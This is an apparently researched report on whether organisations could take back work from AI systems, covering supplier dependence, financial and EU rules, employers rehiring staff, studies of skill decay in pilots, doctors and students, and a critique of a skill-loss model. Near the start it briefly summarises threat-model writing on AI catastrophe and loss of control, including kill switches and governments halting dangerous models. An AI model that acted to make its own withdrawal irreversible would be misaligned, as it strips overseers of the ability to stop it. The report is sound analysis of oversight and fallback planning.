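A second supplier is a sensible precaution against bankruptcy or a bad update, which are probably the most common reasons in the table. But two suppliers may be less independent than they look. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes how generative AI depends on several layers, including chips, cloud computing, data and models, and how some technology companies now sell more than one of these together.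 A bank that switched models could find the new one running in the same company's data centres. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, the top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of those named, up from 18% in 2022, and the top three cloud suppliers for about three-quarters.

Firms in Britain did not yet depend very heavily on outside suppliers for AI at that time. They rated only about 16% of the AI uses those suppliers provided as highly important to their business. But the Board points out that few financial firms could afford to develop generative AI models themselves, so a firm that lost its supplier's model would often have to do without generative AI.

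More fundamentally, changing suppliers sends the office's claims to a different AI system but leaves its caseworkers as out of practice as before. A series of successful switches could even make the office feel safer while its staff became less able to take over the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, explains that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical means to stop a system and still find it very hard to do so, because it has no workable replacement. The paper's test is "whether delegation remains reversible in practice". It does not treat the loss of control as inevitable, and names independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested changeover procedures as ways to make stopping less disruptive.

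### Dependence across a whole society

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applies similar reasoning to governments. His paper *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could prevent them from restraining AI later and rates how easily each could be reversed. He rates society's dependence on AI, together with public support for it, as "difficult" to reverse, and gives the spread of AI chips the same rating. He rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse and the influence of AI companies as reversible.

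The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and the paper doesn't give a method for them. His account of how the developments interact is more useful. In it, dependence and the influence of AI companies each make the other more of a problem. For example, a supplier whose system decides every claim at the benefits office would have a strong argument against any rule forcing the office to switch it off.

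The halt Barnett proposes would avoid much of this difficulty, because the benefits office could keep its existing system. He recommends leaving such systems in use partly because doing so would reduce the material and political sacrifices that restraint requires.

If some existing models were catastrophically dangerous, though, governments would have to monitor how people used AI, perhaps by checking that chips ran only approved models. For many users, the substitute would then be an approved older model. If governments could not trust each other's monitoring, Barnett writes, they might as a last resort switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Earlier models and other suppliers' models that relied on those chips would stop at the same time, so the only remaining options would be using people or ordinary software, or doing less. Barnett says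 this would make restraint significantly more costly. How much more would depend on how many organisations had kept a fallback that uses no AI.

### What the rules require

European financial law comes closest to requiring a substitute in advance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act of 2022 (DORA) covers the computing services, which can include AI, that banks, insurers and similar firms buy from outside. Article 28, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires firms to have exit strategies for services that support critical or important functions. These strategies must allow for the supplier failing or its service getting worse. Before signing a contract for such a service, a firm must also consider whether the supplier is "not easily substitutable" (Springlex, *Article 29 Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level*, 2022) and whether it already relies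 on that supplier for other important services. The contract must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter V*).

These duties are useful, but they are meant for cases where a supplier fails. A bank with a second AI supplier lined up would seem to have a good exit strategy, even if none of its staff could do the work. The transition period also works only if the old service is safe and legal to continue. If a regulator ordered the bank to stop using a model because it was dangerous, the supplier could not keep it running for another six months.

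Regulators have also done little to find out how replaceable AI services are. The Financial Stability Board surveyed financial authorities in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many of the authorities asked firms which outside AI they used. The Board found little evidence that any were examining in depth whether firms could replace it. It proposed some measures they could use:

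- the relative cost and performance of widely used AI services;
- the cost of switching between services, and how long it takes;
- the number of competing suppliers;
- the number of firms whose AI comes as a package from one company.

All four concern the market for AI, so a regulator could not learn from them how many people at a bank could still assess a loan without it. A bank could report low switching costs and a dozen competing suppliers even if it had no staff who could take over the work.

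The Board's 2026 work on sound practices focuses more on people. The June draft describes several kinds of oversight, from a person approving every decision to one who steps in only when the system signals low confidence. It also describes a "kill switch", which may shut a system down completely or move it in stages from automatic to human operation. The staged handover works only if the firm has kept people who are ready to take over. The Board published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. It now says that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses, and that firms should set clear triggers for when an AI agent must ask for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The Board also dropped a suggestion that firms should treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". The guidance is not binding, but Mondaq's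 *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, a lawyers' commentary on the draft, predicts that it will influence how regulators supervise firms.

The EU AI Act would apply directly to the benefits office, since it classes systems that assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 will require developers to design such systems so that people can understand their limits, override their results and stop them. The organisation using the system will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so somebody in the office should be able to recognise a bad decision. But one competent overseer could satisfy the requirement in an office that receives 3,000 claims a week, and the power to stop the system is of little use unless the office has planned who will decide those claims instead.

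### What employers did when AI disappointed them

Several companies have given work back to people after handing it to AI, and in most of these cases the AI kept part of the job.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service roles in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that staff were working overtime to answer them. On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that it had not considered everything relevant to the business. The substitute was the existing staff, who were still available and still knew how to do the work because less than two months had passed.

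Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had claimed its chatbot did the work of about 700 customer service agents, waited longer. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later said that focusing too much on costs had lowered service quality. In 2025 the company began recruiting people again for the more complicated problems but left routine enquiries to the chatbot, so it never had to test whether people could take back the whole task.

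A company that turns back to people may be looking for knowledge its AI lacks. After its AI tools for quality control fell short, Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years. Much of what they knew had never been written down, so it was missing from the data Ford used to train its AI, according to Thubron's *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI*. Some had worked for Ford before, and others came from its suppliers. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* points out that Ford has not said it dismissed them because of AI, so this is not simply a case of firing and rehiring. But Ford could find such people only because they had learned the work before the AI tools arrived. They also mentor younger staff, which should make the supply of skilled engineers last longer.

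Surveys suggest that these reversals are fairly common, though they don't show how common. The staffing firm Robert Half asked about 2,000 American hiring managers whether they had cut a role mainly because of AI and then hired for it again. The figure most often quoted is 32%, but news reports disagree about whether that is a share of all the managers or only of those who had cut a role. Among those who had rehired, 40% said one reason was that AI could not replace people's knowledge of the organisation, and 38% had needed more human checking than they expected. Robert Half earns money by finding staff for employers, so it has an interest in the result.

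Many employers still have people to fall back on if they withdraw an AI system. In October 2025 the research firm Gartner surveyed 321 heads of customer service, and only 20% had reduced their staff while moving to AI, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect*. That is reassuring about staff numbers, but the figure doesn't show what work those staff now do.

These employers also had advantages that an office facing a ban would lack. They chose when to act, could leave the easy work to AI, and were hiring while most of their competitors were not. Their experience is good evidence that people can take back the part of a customer service job that AI does badly, but much weaker evidence that they can take back all of the work at once.

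Ingka, which runs most of the world's Ikea stores, has a chatbot that handles about 47% of customer enquiries. Instead of eliminating around 8,500 jobs, the company retrained many of the staff as interior design advisers. If the chatbot failed, Ingka could ask them to answer enquiries again. But that would take them away from a design business that brought in €1.3 billion in 2024, and the longer they had worked as advisers, the less they would remember about handling enquiries.

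## How quickly do people lose skills that a machine has taken over?

A benefits office needs to know how much its caseworkers have forgotten before it takes decisions back from an AI system. Skill decay is the loss of a learned ability through lack of practice. Researchers can measure it directly only by testing the same people before they stop practising and again afterwards, but some well-known studies of automation lack the first test.

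People can also do badly without a machine for reasons other than forgetting. An experienced caseworker may remember the rules but read files less carefully because she expects the AI system to catch her mistakes. A recruit who has only worked with the system may never have learned to decide a claim alone. The experienced caseworker might be reading carefully again within days, but the office would have to train the recruit from the beginning.

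### What pilots forget

Some of the oldest evidence comes from a 1971 aviation study, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still scan the dials and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at tasks such as remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and doing calculations in their heads. In a 1998 meta-analysis of studies on disused skills, Winfred Arthur and colleagues also found that mental tasks suffer more than physical ones, and that losses grow with time.

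American rules follow a similar pattern, according to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014). The rules allow a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years to fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying by instruments is six months.

Airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to computers. Casner and colleagues recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, and had them fly a simulator with various systems switched off. All 16 had learned to fly by hand and to navigate using radio beacons. Only two ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the display that shows pilots how to move the controls switched off. None still practised navigating by beacon alone.

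| Task, with the relevant automation off | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Staying on course during arrival | 1 of 48 attempts |
| Keeping within 10 knots of the assigned speed during arrival | 7 of 48 attempts |
| Keeping within 300 feet of the assigned altitude during arrival | 5 of 48 attempts |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Recognising the point at which to abandon a landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
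| Flying the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |

The first three tasks mainly test manual control. The pilots did slightly better on these with the autopilot on, but the differences were not statistically significant. The last three test whether pilots know where they are and what comes next. Only one pilot completed all the navigation without a significant error.

The researchers also introduced instrument faults and disabled the warnings that normally identify them. When an altimeter lagged, every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots triggered the warning at least four times.

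Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep their mental skills by following what the computer does, and lose them if they stop paying attention. That is plausible, but pilots who find it hard to concentrate might daydream more and navigate worse without having lost any skill.

A bigger limitation is that nobody had tested these 16 pilots on the same tasks earlier in their careers. The results show which abilities were weak in 2014, but not how far or how fast they had declined. (*The enrichment paradox*, the mathematical model of skill loss, nevertheless treats such error rates as a measured decline.)

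Hand-flying skills may also fade more than these results suggest. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or time since flight school.

The two studies are compatible because they used different measures. Casner and colleagues counted large departures from the assigned course, speed and altitude, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured average deviation. A pilot could avoid large departures and still fly less precisely than before. Long-haul crews also make fewer flights a month, so automation may not be the main reason for the difference.

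### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

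Four Polish centres began using such software in late 2021. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors could not choose which patients had it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

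| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). Doctors found about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations in both periods.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall, because other things may have changed at the same time. One important change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The four centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection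 took.

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But for more than a third of the patients, they didn't know why a doctor had ordered the examination, so they could not fully check whether the two groups were alike.

The results with AI add to the doubt. An earlier trial had found that this software raised detection by about 20%. If the doctors and patients had been the same as before, detection with AI should have reached about 34%, but it was only 25.3%. Either the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, even with the software's help, or the patients had fewer adenomas to find.

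Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The centre with the highest rate before AI, 39.7%, also had the largest drop, 12.1 points. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to the same level. This could have happened if the women had an unusually good autumn before AI.

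Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to find adenomas. They did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so they still had plenty of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused, and feel less responsible, when they have to work without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI.

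### How other researchers replied

When the study appeared, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline (Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025)). A later review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, lists changes in the patients, seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations. The study was the only direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians that the review found.

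Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a kinder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation, in a letter the journal published under the study's own title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole lining of the bowel, or to deciding which growths matter. That could be a sensible use of their time while the AI works, but if a hospital had to withdraw it, the doctors would still be out of practice at spotting growths themselves.

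In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov suggested that the harm might be greater, because the study did not count sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that any loss might be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

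If the Polish result is right, many trials of AI may exaggerate its benefit. They compare doctors using AI with doctors working without it, who may be performing below their old standard because they use AI on other days. In Poland, AI seemed to raise detection by 2.9 points compared with examinations done without it in the same months, but detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than before the software arrived.

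### Norway and Japan found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the lining, including adenomas) of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

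| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, once the researchers adjusted for differences between the less experienced doctors' patients.

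The trial is fairly strong evidence against a large loss of skill among the experienced doctors. Their odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before it (confidence interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise). In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 31% (confidence interval 11% to 47%). A loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one could have gone undetected.

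The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Doctors who are still learning would normally improve over two years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss of skill may wear off once doctors stop using AI. That would be good news for anyone planning to withdraw an AI system, because the Norwegian trial is closer to a real withdrawal. But the experienced Norwegian doctors had found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it, in which case using it would have done little to weaken their skills.

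The Japanese evidence comes from a single centre, which put AI in half of its examination rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023, half of them with AI, after matching the two groups on patient characteristics. Adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over the three years. According to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived continued to improve without it, while weaker ones stayed about the same.

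An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed this as the first robust evidence that long-term use does not erode skill, but noted that the research team included developers of the AI and that the study left out beginners. The doctors also kept working without AI in half the rooms. The Japanese result suggests that people can keep a skill for years if they keep using it regularly. It does not show whether they would keep it after a machine had taken over completely.

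### Students who never learned

Unlike experienced doctors, students are still acquiring their skills. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested how GPT-4 affected students' mathematics learning in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The students practised problems on topics from earlier lessons and then had to work without help.

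During practice, every student had the course notes and textbook. Some also had GPT Base, an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface, and others had GPT Tutor, which had safeguards and gave hints rather than answers. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so differences between them are much better evidence of cause than the Polish comparison. According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower without it than students who had never had AI. GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm.

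Students with GPT Base often copied its answers, including wrong ones, without understanding them, while those with GPT Tutor had to attempt the problems themselves (PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). The researchers also found that how much students thought they had learned did not match how well they did. An employer should therefore be careful about relying on people who trained with AI to judge whether they could manage without it.

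The students with only notes and a textbook had more practice at solving problems themselves, so the 17% gap may have arisen because they improved and the GPT Base group did not. People often cite this experiment as evidence of skill loss, but the gap does not mean that anyone got worse at mathematics. Hamsa Bastani likewise warned that people who use AI as a crutch "won't actually build those fundamental skills" (Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*).

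AI can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people working on algebra or statistics to get hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the two hint groups did not differ significantly from each other. In both experiments, AI did little or no harm when students got hints and still had to do the work.

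Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six trainee doctors and found that those who had learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better than those who had trained conventionally. With only six doctors, differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result. Trainees also learn more easily from software that points out a growth for them to examine than from software that gives them a finished answer.

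### People may also give up sooner

Some effects appear too quickly for forgetting to explain them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes experiments in which people solved problems with an AI assistant that the researchers then took away. The reading-comprehension experiment had 168 participants, all of whom had solved a test problem at the start. On the last three problems, which everyone did without AI, those who had used it earlier solved 76% on average, against 89% for those who had worked alone throughout. The AI group also skipped more problems. Earlier experiments with mathematical problems had similar results.

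Nobody forgets how to read during one experiment, and the paper attributes the gap partly to lower persistence: people who have had help give up more easily when it stops. Lower persistence can't be the whole explanation, because the AI group left 24% of the last problems unsolved but skipped only 8%, so they must have tried and failed on about 16%. The others left only 11% unsolved in total. By then the others had also had more practice at that kind of problem, so some of the gap may again be learning that the AI group missed.

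If reduced effort is the main cause, people might recover as soon as they accept that the help has gone. The experiment ended too early to test this.

### How quickly do people relearn?

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported in 1885 that he could relearn a forgotten list of meaningless syllables faster than he had first learned it. People who seem to have forgotten something often retain part of it, which is the main reason to expect a former caseworker to become useful sooner than a new recruit.

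People relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but it is much less clear how much faster. Casner and colleagues did not retrain their pilots to see how soon they could navigate well again, and the Polish researchers did not follow their doctors after the centres stopped using AI. The Norwegian trial did test doctors after AI was removed, but it found no loss of skill, so there was no recovery to measure. An office that knows only that relearning is faster cannot work out whether to allow its staff two weeks or six months.

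Some practice may also be too narrow to restore what people have lost. Seven of Casner's pilots had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training, yet they handled the faults no better than the other pilots. The researchers thought the training might cover only a few familiar failures. A caseworker who practised only on simple claims might also be unprepared for a difficult one.

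### Which skills fade fastest?

| Ability | What people went without | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems without help | Unaided work for part of one experiment | Worse at once, partly from giving up sooner |
| Spotting growths on a screen | Unaided work on some days, for months or years | Worse within three months in Poland; no loss found in Norway or Japan |
| Remembering procedures and keeping track of a flight | All flying, for four months | Much worse |
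| Controlling an aircraft by hand | All flying, for four months | Little loss if pilots had learned it well |
| Controlling an aircraft precisely | Frequent practice, on long-haul routes | Less precise than short-haul pilots |

The skills most likely to fade within months are those that depend on remembering a sequence of steps and keeping track of a changing situation. Well-learned physical skills seem to last for years, though people become less precise. The drop in the Polish centres, if AI caused it, happened within weeks or months, but it looks more like a lapse of attention than a loss of knowledge.

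The work in the benefits office is closer to a pilot's navigation than to hand-flying. A caseworker has to remember the rules, follow a procedure and notice when a piece of evidence does not fit, so we might expect her to become noticeably worse after a few months without deciding any claims. But none of these studies tested that kind of judgement, in which someone weighs conflicting documents and often never finds out whether the decision was right, and none followed the same people through many years in which a machine did nearly all of their work.

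An office could measure its own staff's loss of skill if it started early enough. Van de Sande's group recommends that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods with the AI switched off. For the benefits office, this would mean testing caseworkers on a set of claims before the AI system arrives, then on similar claims every few months afterwards with the system switched off. If the office waits until it has to withdraw the system, it will have no earlier scores for comparison, which was also the problem for the researchers who tested the 747 pilots.

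## Can a lost human capacity be rebuilt in time to serve as the substitute?

People generally relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but it doesn't follow that a whole organisation could relearn one before a deadline. A few organisations have had to try, and their success depended partly on what their staff remembered and partly on whether anyone else could still teach the work.

### An accounting firm without its software

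The closest parallel to an office losing its AI system is a Finnish accounting firm that gave up a program for managing fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the firm under the pseudonym AccComp.

The program calculated depreciation, which spreads the cost of an asset over the years a company uses it. Finnish companies can report different amounts of depreciation in their accounts and to the tax office, and someone has to track the accumulated difference. AccComp's accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program did everything else, including completing the tax form.

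*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a longer study of the same firm, dates the program's use from 2008 to 2015, although the earlier paper puts it at over a decade. Managers then moved everything to one general accounting system, without realising how much the old program did. The accountants went back to spreadsheets. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began to ask why figures in the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. The old program had done this automatically, and some of the accountants had not known it was a task. When planning the new system, the firm had left out what people called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that recorded these differences.

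Some knowledge had survived inside the firm. The head of the unit knew this kind of accounting well, and one accountant had managed fixed assets for years before the program was introduced. Two others had joined around the time it was introduced and had never learned the harder cases. The employee whose job was to keep colleagues up to date with the rules disliked the managers' decision and left soon afterwards.

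First, consultants from the company that made the program traced the missing figures and corrected the tax reports. The accountants then studied the law and the program's manual, and compared their own calculations with old records they could still open. They worked through example cases together, attended compulsory courses run by the Chamber of Commerce, and wrote manuals for their successors.

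By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, though they may not have fully recovered. Nobody tested them, so this judgement rests on interviews. Two years is a long time for qualified accountants to spend relearning one part of their job, although they also had other work to do.

An office that lost an AI system might find it harder to get help. AccComp's consultants understood depreciation because their company had written the rules into the program. A company that supplies AI for deciding benefit claims may employ nobody who can decide a claim, and may have no written rules for caseworkers to study. The office would still have its old decisions, but perhaps not a reliable record of the reasons for them.

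AccComp had also taken precautions. The program could explain its calculations, and the employee who later left had attended outside courses and trained the others. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, and one often stopped listening during the training because she assumed the software already had the rules built in. Managers encouraged the other accountants to attend such courses but did not require it or check what the accountants knew. As long as the tax reports were correct, nobody had a pressing reason to do either.

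### Controllers, navigators and weapons designers

In August 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 American air traffic controllers who had gone on strike. No machine had taken over their work, so the country had lost people and not the skill itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept aircraft flying with supervisors, controllers who had not joined the strike and military controllers, and it limited the number of flights. Experienced controllers also had to train the recruits, who needed long practice at their own airport or control centre after their classroom course. The FAA took years to rebuild a fully qualified workforce, though it restored most flights long before then.

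The dismissed controllers still knew how to do the job, but the government barred them from returning until 1993. An organisation that counts on its former staff as a fallback should therefore check that it could rehire them and that they would want to come back.

In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn celestial navigation, which uses the positions of the sun and stars, because satellite navigation had made it seem unnecessary. The Academy brought the subject back in 2015, when the Navy worried that an enemy could disrupt satellite signals. The Navy could restart lessons quickly because almanacs and instruction books still existed, older officers remembered the method, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. It is harder to say when its officers became good enough to rely on the stars in an emergency, because a short course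 does not make someone proficient.

Celestial navigation was relatively easy to recover because earlier navigators had written down nearly every step. Other work depends on judgement that experts find hard to put into words. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Designers have to judge, for example, how far to trust a computer's prediction about a new design, and they learn this from experienced colleagues and from tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if all design work stopped for long enough, the last people with this judgement would retire, and their successors would have to reinvent part of it even though they had the documents. They accepted that reinventing a bomb would be easier than inventing the first one, because everybody would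 know it was possible.

Deciding a disability claim takes both kinds of knowledge. The rules are in a manual, but a caseworker learns how much weight to give a vague medical letter mostly by reading many such letters and discussing the difficult ones with colleagues.

### A model of skill and delegation

*The enrichment paradox* tries to calculate when people lose a skill to AI and whether they can regain it. It uses two quantities that vary between 0 and 1. Skill, H, is 0 when people cannot do the work at all and 1 when they have mastered it. Delegation, D, is the share of the work they give to AI. Skill changes over time according to

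dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, with its speed set by α, and the second represents forgetting, with its speed set by β. People learn only from the share of work they still do, 1 − D. They learn slowly when they know very little, because they have little to build on, and when they are close to mastery. The small number ε, set at 0.01, represents what they could still learn from courses or books after losing the skill completely.

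A second equation describes how much people delegate:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

K is the AI's ability on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ measures how strongly they respond. The δ term represents social pressure, which makes each person delegate faster as others delegate more.

The paper simulates 100 people over 200 steps and repeats the simulation many times for different values of K. When K is below 0.80, average skill stays above 0.80. It falls to 0.59 when K is 0.85, to 0.16 when K is 0.90 and to 0.05 when K is 0.95. The paper therefore puts a critical threshold at about 0.85, beyond which a small improvement in AI causes human skill to collapse.

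The threshold near K = 0.85 is uncertain. It appears in the simulation, where random variation can push people into delegating more, but in the equations alone, people who have full skill and delegate nothing stay that way for any K below 1. The simulated people also start with a skill of about 0.8. Because delegation rises when AI is better than people, the threshold may partly reflect that starting point.

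The threshold is also hard to apply to real AI. The paper estimates K by dividing an AI model's score on four tests, including law and medical exams, by the score of human experts. This gives 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4, so AI would have crossed the threshold in March 2023. But doing a doctor's job takes more than passing a medical exam, and the paper describes its figures as upper bounds.

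The paper's main comparison with real data uses the mathematics scores of 15-year-olds in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Its model takes internet use as a measure of delegation and follows the scores closely with only three fitted numbers. The close fit is impressive, but other changes in schools could have produced the same pattern, and using the internet isn't the same as giving one's work to AI. The paper describes the threshold as a hypothesis that studies still need to test.

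It also simulates rules that reserve some work for people. The table shows average skill when K is 0.9.

| Share of work reserved for people | Average skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper emphasises that reserving 20% of the work for people to do without AI preserves 92% more skill than having no rule. The arithmetic is right, but an office that followed this advice would have staff with less than half their original skill (0.305, down from 0.8). In this simulation, people keep more than half of full skill only when they do 40% of the work without AI.

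### Does lost skill stay lost?

According to the paper, people who have lost a skill completely can hardly recover it, even if the AI disappears. It gives the time needed as roughly 1/(αε), which is 100/α when ε is 0.01. We can check this by solving its own equation. Once the AI has gone, D is 0 and the forgetting term vanishes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Rearranging this and splitting the fraction into two parts gives

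α dt = dH / [(H + ε)(1 − H)] = [1/(1 + ε)] × [1/(H + ε) + 1/(1 − H)] dH

Integrating from a starting skill H₀ to a target H₁ gives the recovery time t:

αt = [1/(1 + ε)] × { ln[(H₁ + ε)/(1 − H₁)] − ln[(H₀ + ε)/(1 − H₀)] }

Suppose that the target is 0.8. For people who have fallen to 0.5,

αt = (ln 4.05 − ln 1.02)/1.01 = (1.399 − 0.020)/1.01 ≈ 1.4

For people who have lost everything,

αt = (ln 4.05 − ln 0.01)/1.01 = (1.399 + 4.605)/1.01 ≈ 5.9

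Recovery therefore takes about 1.4/α from half skill and 5.9/α from zero. In this equation learning speeds up as skill returns, so the slow start is fairly short. The figure of 100/α would be right only if people kept learning at their initial pace until mastery. The paper's own figures are also inconsistent. Its supplement gives about 2,000 units of time for going from zero skill to 0.5 when α is 0.05, whereas the equation gives about 92. Elsewhere the paper reports a recovery time of 77.8 units with the same ε.

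To convert these results into years, we need to know whether α is a rate per week, month or year, and the paper doesn't give the unit. It uses an α of 0.05 in the simulations, 0.013 for the school scores and 1 when estimating how fast people forget. The table shows how much the answer depends on this choice.

| Skill when the AI is withdrawn | α = 0.05 per week | α = 0.05 per month | α = 0.05 per year | α = 0.013 per year |
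|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 2.3 years | 27 years | 105 years |
| 0.1 | 1.3 years | 5.8 years | 69 years | 267 years |
| 0 | 2.3 years | 9.9 years | 119 years | 457 years |

A rate of 0.013 a year cannot be the speed at which a person learns, though the last column would support the paper's warning that a society might need centuries to recover. On the paper's scale, the average mathematics score in the OECD's mostly wealthy countries was about 0.64 in 2003. At that speed, a child who started from nothing would need almost 400 years of practice to reach this score, but pupils reach it by age 15. The figure may describe how slowly a country's test results change, but an office can't use it to predict how soon its caseworkers would be useful again.

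Whatever the unit, getting back to 0.8 from half skill takes slightly less than a quarter as long as learning from zero. If a new caseworker needed six months of training, an experienced colleague who had fallen to half skill would need about six weeks. This ratio comes from the shape of the learning curve assumed in the paper, and no experiment has tested it, so it's only a rough starting point for a plan.

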